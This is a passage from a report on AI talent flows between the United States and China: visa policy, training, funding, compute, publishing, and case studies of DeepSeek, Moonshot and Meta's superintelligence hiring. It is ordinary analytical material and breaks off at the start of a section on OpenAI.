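Both governments have changed the rules for researchers since these groups began their careers. An order Trump issued in 2020 still bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. Damien Ma, co-author of the Carnegie count, called for the order's repeal in a Washington Post article that 凤凰网 summarised in November 2026. The current administration has also tightened student visa rules and begun to revoke the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government. According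 to The Economist, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' links to institutions in China.

Many foreign graduates who take a job in America need an H-1B, a work visa for skilled employees. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on employers who hire H-1B workers from outside the country. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports that a federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states. The judge ruled that it was an illegal tax, and in July a court refused to revive it. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa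 Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Trump nevertheless renewed the order in September for another year and added further limits on hiring skilled foreigners.

The administration is also trying another legal route. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the yearly limit. Unlike the blocked fee, this one would apply when an employer hires someone already in the country, such as a Chinese student who has finished a doctorate at an American university. As of late 2026, it still appears to be a proposal.

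A frontier lab that pays a junior researcher about $350,000 a year can afford a single charge of $103,265, but a start-up with little money would find it much harder to pay. The best-known researchers can also apply for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. The fee would probably affect which employers can hire foreign talent, and which less established people get a chance, more than it would keep famous researchers out.

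China has run national recruitment programmes since the 2000s, most notably the Thousand Talents Program of 2008. A current one, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. Cities and provinces have added their own schemes. In October 2025 the government also introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers enter without an employer to sponsor them. The visa can also help people born in China who have taken another nationality. Foreigners are still rare in Chinese AI, according to Carnegie's 2025 count.

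China is making it easier to enter the country but harder for AI staff to leave. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes earlier reports that the authorities stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad because they feared that Western companies would poach them. Since 15 September 2026, new rules have also let officials stop people from leaving if they suspect them of illegal exports or of technology deals that could endanger Chinese industry or technology. Later that month, the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* reported that start-up founders, leading researchers and managers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's permission even for short private trips. The restrictions now extend to their spouses and children.

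These controls will make future retention rates harder to interpret, since a high rate may partly reflect people who would have left if they could. They may also discourage researchers abroad from returning. A researcher in California weighing an offer from Beijing now has to consider whether the whole family could later travel freely.

### Measured effects of visa rules

The evidence that immigration rules affect where scientists live comes mostly from outside AI. Shvadron and colleagues cite Kahn and MacGarvie (2020) and Glennon (2024) as evidence that policy strongly affects how many foreign graduates stay. Kahn and MacGarvie studied delays in granting permanent residence to science and engineering graduates. These delays allow a useful comparison because they depend heavily on country of birth, so two people with the same doctorate from the same department can face very different waits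 if one was born in India and the other in Germany.

Immigration restrictions may push work abroad. Shvadron and colleagues also point to evidence that companies that can't hire the people they need in the United States move operations to where those people are. An American lab that can't get a visa for a researcher might therefore employ that person in Toronto or London. A count of researchers by workplace would record this as a loss for the United States, although the researcher would still be working for an American company.

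For top AI researchers, the effect of any particular rule is much less certain. Carnegie names visa limits as a likely reason why more Chinese graduates stay at home, but other explanations also fit the timing. Most of the rise in retention since 2019 came in the first three years. Those years included the 2020 order, long visa delays, rapid growth in Chinese AI research, and pandemic border restrictions in both countries. The H-1B fee can't explain any of the rise, because researchers submitted their papers for the 2025 conference months before Trump announced the fee.

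A better test would compare graduates whom the 2020 order covers with similar graduates whom it doesn't. If the share staying in China rose much more among the covered graduates, visa policy would probably be the cause. If it rose equally in both groups, better opportunities in China would be the more likely explanation.

### What researchers say about leaving

Kwan reports a survey of Chinese scientists in America, run by the Asian American Scholar Forum from December 2021 to March 2022, in which 72% said they did not feel safe doing research in the country and 61% were considering leaving. In another survey, from 2021, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. One reason was the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. Nearly 90% of the people prosecuted under it were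 of Chinese descent, and many high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in those years collapsed. The government has since ended the programme.

In the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 13 of 100 left the United States in six years. The gap between this 13% and the survey's 61% suggests that most people who consider leaving don't go, at least not quickly, though the comparison is loose because the survey covered scientists in many fields. A March 2025 poll by the journal Nature may also overstate how many people will leave. About 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, of all nationalities, said they were considering leaving because of the administration's effect on research. People who are angry or worried are also more likely to answer such a poll.

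Interviews give a better idea of the tradeoffs people weigh. The Economist spoke with early-career researchers who had recently moved back to China or gone back and forth. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained about fierce competition and long hours at Chinese companies. But they said a strong job market, interesting work and being close to family outweighed those drawbacks.

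Pay probably draws most researchers towards America, at least early in their careers, because DeepSeek pays junior researchers roughly half what OpenAI or Anthropic does, or less. But Damien Ma told reporters that the shift towards China was "both a push and a pull", and The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) mentions pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as an attraction. The pay gap may be small for senior researchers. Yao Shunyu, for instance, left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies.

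Researchers care about the computing power available in a particular job, even though American labs' freedom to buy the best chips should favour the United States too. A Chinese student at Princeton told Nikkei of a rumour that staff at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. The student was considering a job at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and said it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company if the rumour was true.

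## How AI research is organised in the United States and China

What a researcher achieves after a move depends heavily on who funds the work at the new institution, how many chips the researcher can use and who chooses the problems. In both countries, companies now do nearly all the frontier work. The two systems differ more in how they select and train people, how public money reaches research and how much the companies publish.

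### Training

American universities train AI researchers mainly through the doctorate, which usually takes five or six years, and most of the students come from abroad. The Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American computing departments counted 1,909 new doctorates in computer science in 2025. About half (962) went to foreign students, but the true share is probably higher because departments did not report the residency of another 410 graduates. Among graduates whose residency was reported, 64% were foreign. Among students who began a doctorate in 2025, 70% were.

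The number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Too few funded places and trouble with visas are more likely causes than a lack of applicants. At the departments that reported every year, foreign applications for computing doctorates rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, to 29,071, and domestic ones by 44%, to 6,419. Many people apply to several departments, so there are fewer applicants than applications. The number of doctorates awarded is still at a record because the classes that started between 2020 and 2022 were large. The smaller class of 2025 won't reach the job market until around 2030.

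Among 2025 graduates from American universities whose departments knew their first job, 62% went into industry and 32% into academia. About 93% of those with a known location stayed in the United States, and only 23 went to China. However, departments had lost track of 621 of the 2,093 graduates, and those who left the country are probably harder to trace.

The group that specialises in AI is small. Stanford HAI counts 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who went into industry, academia or government in 2024. Industry hired 288 of them, only slightly more than the 280 it hired in 2022, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. This is some evidence against the common worry that companies are drawing researchers away from universities, but the shift may not last. In computing as a whole, industry's share fell to 55% in 2024 but returned to 61% in 2025.

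China does more of its planning at the undergraduate level. The Ministry of Education keeps a national list of degree subjects, and in 2018 it recognised AI as separate from computer science. MacroPolo's *How Realistic Are Chinese University AI Ambitions?* (2023) counted more than 2,300 new AI programmes over the next five years. Zou (2026), in *Universities cater to AI study demand*, reports that more than 600 universities now offer an undergraduate degree in AI, up from 35 in 2018.

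Some of this growth comes from renaming existing programmes. New AI schools often combine programmes in computer science, big data and automation, according to MyCOS, an education research institute that Zou cites. In the United States, the government's list of degree subjects has included AI and robotics for about a decade, but very few universities use the category, and most count their AI students under computer science. A comparison of the number of AI degrees in the two countries would therefore mostly reflect differences in how universities label them.

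The Chinese government also directs student places towards subjects it favours. Its "double first-class" scheme gives extra support to selected universities and disciplines. China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026) reports that several of these universities added places for 2026, including 600 at Southeast University, mainly in fields such as AI and chips. *China Adds 38 New College Majors, Including Embodied AI and Low-Altitude Economy* (Lin, 2026) reports that the ministry is also backing nine universities that want to teach embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Some academics object, including Fang Fuquan, president of Capital Normal University, who told a Beijing newspaper that AI is a technology rather than a science and warned against pursuing it at the expense of mathematics and physics. If Fang is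 right, the expansion could produce many engineers but few people with theoretical expertise.

Frontier labs recruit heavily from a much smaller group. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, returned to China in 2004 after almost 40 years in America and founded the Yao Class at Tsinghua University a year later. Tsinghua's *About Yao Class* describes an undergraduate degree taught in English, with tracks in computer science, AI and quantum information. Every student spends time at a university abroad and works on research projects throughout the final year. Most American students wouldn't do that much research before graduate school. Peking University has a similar programme, the Turing Class.

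Graduates of the Yao Class have founded start-ups, influenced government policy and become professors, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. It is hard to judge how much the teaching contributed, since the class admits students who would probably have done well anywhere. Tsinghua opened a College of AI in 2024, also under Yao. Yao (2025) told its students in *Message From Dean* that the college started from scratch and filled its first posts by making AI researchers from elsewhere in Tsinghua adjunct professors. A new institute staffed this way adds fewer researchers than its opening suggests, at least at first.

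### Employers

Of the AI Index's 95 notable models of 2025, 50 were American and 30 Chinese, with South Korea third at 5. Companies working alone made 87 of the models, and companies and universities jointly made another 5. These counts are rough because Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria such as record results and citations, and a model counts towards a country if at least one of its authors works there.

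A few companies account for most of the American total. Stanford HAI lists 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 7 from Anthropic and 5 from Elon Musk's xAI. In China, the shopping and cloud company Alibaba made 11, DeepSeek made 4, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu (now known as Z.ai) made 3 each. Tsinghua University took part in 4. It must have made at least three of them with outside partners, since universities working alone produced only one notable model worldwide.

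DeepSeek shows how small a frontier employer can be. It had only about 200 people when its models became famous in early 2025, according to King's College London's *Chinese education and the plan for technology dominance*. Many more researchers work at the institutions that publish most. Zhang's article on the decade to 2024 gives these numbers of AI researchers, counted from published papers:

| Institution | Kind | AI researchers |
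|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research body | 3,453 |
| Tsinghua University | University | 2,667 |
| Google | Company | 2,569 |
| Microsoft | Company | 2,461 |
| Stanford University | University | 2,385 |
| MIT | University | 2,191 |
| Peking University | University | 2,123 |
| Tencent | Company | 992 |
| Alibaba | Company | 633 |

Google and Microsoft each have about as many publishing researchers as Stanford or MIT, while Tencent has fewer than half as many as Peking University. American companies were also important employers inside China. Zhang reports that Microsoft had 714 AI researchers there, more than Alibaba had in total. The table, like the conference counts, leaves out anyone who doesn't publish.

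The state employs a larger share of researchers in China than in the United States. China's biggest research body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs more than 100 institutes across the sciences. Government institutions wrote 25% of China's AI papers in 2024, compared with 12% or 13% in the United States, while companies wrote 18% in China and about 25% in the United States. China also has newer institutes that work more like company labs. The science ministry and Beijing's city government backed the Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit that opened in 2018, and Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020. Both train large models and release many of them publicly. The nearest equivalent in the United States is probably the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which a private donor founded.

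### How universities and companies share people

Professors who found companies or hold several posts create many of the links between Chinese universities and companies. The start-up Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua research group under Tang Jie, a professor who also led work on Wu Dao, the first very large model from the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI. Students from the group could therefore move between the university, the institute and the start-up without changing supervisor or city. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor in Hong Kong, founded the computer vision company SenseTime and later directed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Wire China (2026) calls Tsinghua one of the main engines of China's AI talent boom because of the start-ups that have come out of it.

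These links may be common only at the top universities. Wu Dengsheng, whose company produced the data in Zhang's article, sees an "invisible wall" between Chinese universities and business. According to Wu, fewer than 15% of Chinese university researchers have ties to industry, compared with 37% at Carnegie Mellon. The comparison is unfair to China because it sets one of America's most commercially connected universities against a whole country. But Wu's figure is compatible with the links described above if Tsinghua and a few other universities have many ties to industry and the hundreds with new AI degrees have hardly any.

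In the United States, knowledge moves between institutions mostly when people change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. Across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, the 10% of companies that hired the most took 73% of the people who left AI jobs at other companies in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. The study estimates that a US company that has hired ten times as many AI staff as another will attract about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about 9 times for other jobs.

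However, a leading position is easier to lose in AI than elsewhere. About 27% of the most central American companies in the AI network dropped out of that group in a typical year, compared with 10% in the network for other jobs. Li and colleagues have no data on China, and their records end just as ChatGPT set off a new round of hiring. They also count anyone whose job description contains an AI keyword, so most people in the data do not work on anything close to frontier AI.

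American companies also buy whole teams without taking over the companies they work for. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired two of its founders and most of its staff. A year later Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Chinese companies compete for staff as well, and according to Stan, AI and chip companies there are giving engineers shares to keep them.

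Jakub Pachocki and Luo Fuli are two well-known researchers whose careers followed common routes. Pachocki took a first degree in Warsaw, then a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Carnegie Mellon, working on fast algorithms. After a research post at Harvard, Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017, led the training of GPT-4 and became chief scientist in 2024. Luo studied at Beijing Normal University and took a master's degree in computational linguistics at Peking University, then worked on language models at Alibaba's research academy. Luo next joined DeepSeek, contributed to its second large model and later moved to the phone maker Xiaomi to lead its model team.

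Pachocki and Luo have been far more successful than average, but their routes into research were ordinary. About two thirds of top researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad, as Pachocki did, and nearly all of those in China took theirs in China, as Luo did. Luo reached a frontier lab without a doctorate or any study overseas. If that is becoming normal, China can expand its research workforce faster than a country where most researchers first spend five or six years on a doctorate.

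### Money

Governments fund most open research, while companies fund most frontier models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about 15% of the papers named a type of funder. Of those, about 85% had government money and 29% had company money, and some had both. The true share of papers with government money is probably lower, because government agencies usually require researchers to acknowledge grants, while employees of companies such as Google have no grant to acknowledge.

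The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university computing research in the United States. Its total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). These figures imply that researchers submitted about 9% more proposals. Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects, but the same pattern would appear if the NSF had simply paid more of its multi-year grants in advance.

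Their figures on university spending fit that conclusion better. Among 57 departments that award doctorates, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. A strong researcher at a weaker university now has a harder time getting started, which the head counts would not show.

American companies operate on a much larger scale than the federal AI competitions that Allen and Taufer describe. The largest of those competitions is a $293 million Energy Department programme, while OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 are about $50 billion, roughly 170 times as much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, projected capital spending of $175–185 billion for the same year. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the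 first quarter of 2026.

In China, public money reaches companies as well as universities. Central and local authorities run *guidance funds*, which invest state money in industries the government wants to develop. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so figures for private investment understate China's total. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though most of it probably came in the later years. The estimate also covers every kind of AI company, including many that have never built a language model. American private investment in generative AI still exceeded that of China and Europe combined by a wide margin.

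China's frontier companies get their money in different ways. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for research out of profits from shopping, games and advertising. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Moonshot has relied on private investors, including Alibaba. Zhipu has both private and state investors. In March 2025, it announced investments from state-owned companies or funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. These investments look more like local governments competing for a promising company than like a single national plan.

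### Access to compute

Universities trail companies most in compute. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) at a time. About 85% of the researchers had no budget to rent more from a cloud company.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. The estimate is based on OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power, divided by the power needed for each chip and its supporting equipment. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services and the hourly price of a GPU, gives a broadly similar result. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100 equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI therefore had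 about 400,000 times as many chips as the typical academic could use, although its researchers had to share them with hundreds of millions of customers.

Frontier companies can rent their chips instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. A start-up with enough money from investors can therefore get frontier compute within months, but a university department with the same ideas can't.

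Published papers show a similar pattern in academic research. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per paper but a mean of 46, because a few papers used far more than the rest. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. When they surveyed authors, 46% of those they could check had used more GPUs than their paper showed, and 15% had used fewer. They found no strong difference in the number of GPUs between academic and company papers, most likely because companies publish their small experiments and keep the large ones private.

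Papers that used more compute were cited more in Hao and colleagues' sample, but this may be partly because well-known labs have both more chips and more readers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading conferences on language processing and reached the more cautious conclusion in its title. Compute certainly limits which questions academics can study. Only 13% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, while almost half dealt with running finished models. The pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the others.

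The American government tries to narrow the gap with shared facilities. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource gives researchers and teachers free access to computers and data, and it supported about 900 teams in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. An older network of shared academic computers is open to everyone, but between 2014 and 2023 about 71% of its users came from the most research-intensive universities. Universities also need technical staff to keep their clusters working, and experts interviewed for *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that companies poach them.

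Another approach is to give academics access to companies' models. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes partnerships through which the NSF and the Energy Department let researchers use commercial models as part of a grant. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own access programmes, which *After the Award* (2026) lists. With such access, academics can test a finished model or use it as a tool, but they can't find out how a different training method would have changed it.

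Chinese companies have the same advantage over universities at home, but they have less access to chips than their American competitors. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, still accounts for a small share of the world's AI computing power. According to Stanford HAI, the largest American models still use more training compute than the largest Chinese ones, though the recent American figures are estimates because the companies no longer publish them. Several Chinese cities offer vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute, which help start-ups and smaller research groups more than large companies such as Alibaba.

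China may have more top researchers than the United States, but because of these shortages, each of them probably has less compute for experiments. If ideas need large trials before anyone can trust them, having less compute per researcher offsets some of China's advantage in numbers.

### Publication and open-weight release

For most of the past decade, American companies published more AI papers than Chinese ones. According to Zhang, the totals for 2015 to 2024 were 10,330 and 5,748. The companies behind the most capable models have since become more secretive. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available only through an online service that the developer controls. The developers of 80 did not release the training code, and only four models came with open-source training code. Companies' share of the 100 most cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, while their share of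 notable models kept growing.

Many Chinese companies instead release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Egypt Independent reports that both the government and developers see this as a way to speed up progress and compete with American companies. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. A company that is behind, or has too few chips to serve customers worldwide, loses relatively little by giving a model away, and it gains users, a reputation among researchers and free improvements from outsiders.

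There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba keeps the weights of its largest Qwen models private, while Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Releasing the weights also reveals only part of the work behind a model. Someone who downloads it can run it, adapt it and study its behaviour, but can't see the training data, the code or the failed experiments. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the data and code for its Olmo models, but very few other developers do.

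Academic research in both countries depends on these releases. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, Llama was the most common model, because researchers can take an open-weight model apart and retrain it in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. A company's decision to release a model therefore affects what thousands of people outside the company can work on.

### Who chooses the research topics

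Professors at American universities can propose any research project they like. The National Science Foundation sends each proposal to other scientists for review, and its officials then decide which to fund. The government decides how much money each programme gets, and sensible professors take that into account when choosing what to propose. Chinese universities also leave most daily choices to professors, but the Education Ministry has more influence over what they teach, and state programmes and institutes account for more of the research.

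In companies, managers decide mainly by allocating compute, since a large experiment needs somebody's approval.

| Institution | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Professors propose; federal agencies choose programmes and reviewers rank proposals | Professors propose; ministries set programmes and approve degree subjects |
| State research bodies | Energy Department laboratories follow federal missions | The Chinese Academy of Sciences and city-backed institutes combine state missions with their own projects |
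| Large companies | Executives divide compute between research and products | Executives do the same, with more attention to official goals |
| Start-ups | Founders choose, within what investors will pay for | Founders choose, but some of the investors are local governments |

Official documents suggest that China's system is less centralised than the single chain of command people often describe. The government published its plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026, and DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, introduces it as a central orienting document that signals targets and some likely tools. Such a plan is detailed enough to help a mayor choose which industries to favour, but not to help an engineer at DeepSeek choose a model design. The AI education plan of April 2026 carries the names of the Education Ministry and four other departments, so even a plan for teaching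 requires negotiation among departments.

DeepSeek's history also suggests that the Chinese state sometimes gives companies its approval only after they succeed. DeepSeek was a private company funded by a hedge fund. Xi Jinping invited its founder to a meeting of business leaders in February 2025, a few weeks after its models had alarmed American investors. Official approval brought controls, including the travel restrictions on senior AI staff.

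The American government steers research more than its free-market image suggests. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science under the Energy Department. Its $293 million competition opened in March 2026 and gave applicants about six weeks for the first stage. Allen and Taufer point out that this short deadline favours universities that already have large teams and administrative staff. Export controls and visa rules also steer research, since they affect which chips foreign labs can buy and whom American labs can hire.

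Allen and Taufer worry that researchers increasingly need to match a few national priorities, such as AI and quantum computing, to win funding, and that universities then hire in the same areas. They raise this as a question for the profession and don't measure the effect. A study could test it by comparing the topics of funded and rejected proposals before and after a priority begins. If researchers had only reworded their applications, their later papers would look much the same as their earlier ones.

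Public documents also show formal powers better than informal influence. A Chinese founder may drop a project after a conversation with an official, and an American executive may choose one in the hope of a defence contract. Neither choice would appear in a plan or a budget. Informal influence is probably stronger in China, where the courts give little protection to a company that displeases the authorities, but nobody has measured how often it changes what researchers work on.

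## Case studies of labs and their teams

Analysts use case studies to learn what a team of a given size and quality can produce, which lists of researchers' employers don't show. They pick a lab that has released a strong model, look up who made it, and compare the model with those of labs that had more people, money or chips. Chinese labs are especially useful for this because most have far less compute than the leading American ones.

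### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after the first proprietary model of the same standard. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Many commentators described DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. Zegart and Johnston (2025) checked this in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* by looking up the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published their study and a June 2026 update that covers two more papers.

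| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| No affiliation outside China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At least one American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with a known history had worked and studied only in China. Of the 49 with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent just one year in the United States, and nine had spent five or more. Authors with American ties were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each by 2026.

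Zegart and Johnston traced the authors using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that builds a profile for each author from the institutions printed on their papers. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 people and arranged each person's institutions by date to get a career path. The method is quick, but it can confuse people who share a name. The American institutions in their results include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a cancer centre in Houston and a maker of fuel cells. OpenAlex probably merged the records of different people, since one of the authors appears only as "B. Zhang", although some AI researchers do work with hospitals.

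The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may be another example. Zegart and Johnston describe him as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but a company profile by Exovera (2025) says he took both his bachelor's and master's degrees at Zhejiang University and mentions no American post. Such errors add foreign ties that never existed and inflate citation counts, particularly for authors who seem to have American experience.

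Other errors work in the opposite direction. Someone who took a master's degree in London without publishing a paper there would appear never to have left China. The 2026 update also has no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors. The share who never left China could be from 41% to 65%, depending on where those 85 people studied and worked. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, avoids the problem of merged names by reading the team's online biographies, and also finds that most members were educated in China. The main finding is therefore fairly secure, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

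The author lists include people who aren't researchers. Of the 197 people on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. The first paper didn't list such people, so the later lists are longer partly because they credit more kinds of staff. The lists also don't show who had the important ideas, although the R1 paper marks 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors.

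DeepSeek's core team may be less stable than its author lists suggest. In the update, 31 people are on all seven papers, and they must be the same 31 who were on all of the first five, since anyone on all seven was also on those. But the 2025 list includes Luo Fuli, who has since moved to Xiaomi. If DeepSeek still credits former employees, the count doesn't show that the team has stayed together.

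Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities train researchers who then leave. Their data can't show how common this is, because everyone in the sample worked on models for a Chinese company. Even if nearly all Chinese researchers in America stayed, as 87 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed did, most people in this sample would live in China. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) makes the more defensible point that the United States can't take a lead in talent for granted. DeepSeek got close to the frontier with a staff that had mostly trained in China.

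DeepSeek's management may also have helped. According to Exovera, all of its researchers reported directly to Liang, who encouraged them to try bold ideas and valued basic ability and creativity over experience. But DeepSeek has not kept its position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that V4, released in April 2026, trailed American models on benchmarks, even though more people had worked on DeepSeek's papers by then.

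### Moonshot and its founder

By late 2026, Moonshot was the leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and co-wrote two influential papers on language models there before returning to China. A head count would record his return as one researcher moving from the United States to China.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot matters. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. In October 2026 the best American model scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The best open-weight models from other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. Without Moonshot, the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese open-weight model would have been 26 points instead of 12.

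This overstates how much depended on Yang. DeepSeek's entry was a "Flash" model, a label companies normally give to smaller and cheaper versions. If Moonshot had never existed, its engineers, investors and chips would have gone elsewhere, and another lab might have done nearly as well. Still, if one returnee in ten starts the country's best lab, the average effect of a returnee is large even though most have little effect.

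### Meta's attempt to buy a frontier team

Meta ran the most expensive test of whether a company can reach the frontier by paying for talent. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. That summer, it bought a stake in Scale AI and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple for its new superintelligence lab. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the lab's chief scientist.

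Reports of Meta's pay offers to AI researchers vary widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that the three had received such a sum. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later.

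Even the largest of these figures is small beside Meta's other spending. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes Meta's plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years, or about $200 billion a year. A package of $1.5 billion over six years costs $250 million a year, about an eighth of 1% of that. If one person's judgement makes the rest of the spending even slightly more productive, the package pays for itself. Compute can therefore be the more important input even when pay is very high. Pay may even rise with compute, because good decisions are worth more when more chips depend on them.

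The new lab released its first model on 8 April 2026, less than a year after the hiring began (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Meta released the model's fourth version, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index* that only two Claude models ranked higher on Artificial Analysis's index, although the version tested was available only to Meta's partners. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company considered itself level with the leaders. In October Meta also released an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*).

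Meta's position looked weaker two months later. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44, below the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. The drop from the old score of 62 doesn't show a decline, because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index in October, with a different scale. A version of Muse Wonder did lead one of the nine tests, and Muse Ember was the cheapest model at its level.

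The hiring probably helped Meta recover, since it went from a failed release to third place on a leading index in about 17 months, but it did not give Meta a lasting lead. Meta had already been close to the best proprietary models before any of the famous offers, with Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind them in July 2024. Meta was also buying far more compute during the recovery, so it is impossible to say how much the new researchers contributed.

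Some of the researchers also left soon after they were hired. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was leaving Meta less than a year after joining. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off his departure until the Muse launch succeeded. A couple of weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines earlier the same year. When people change employers this often, what they know about training models soon reaches several companies, and the lab that paid for it gets only a brief advantage.

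### OpenAI after its founders left

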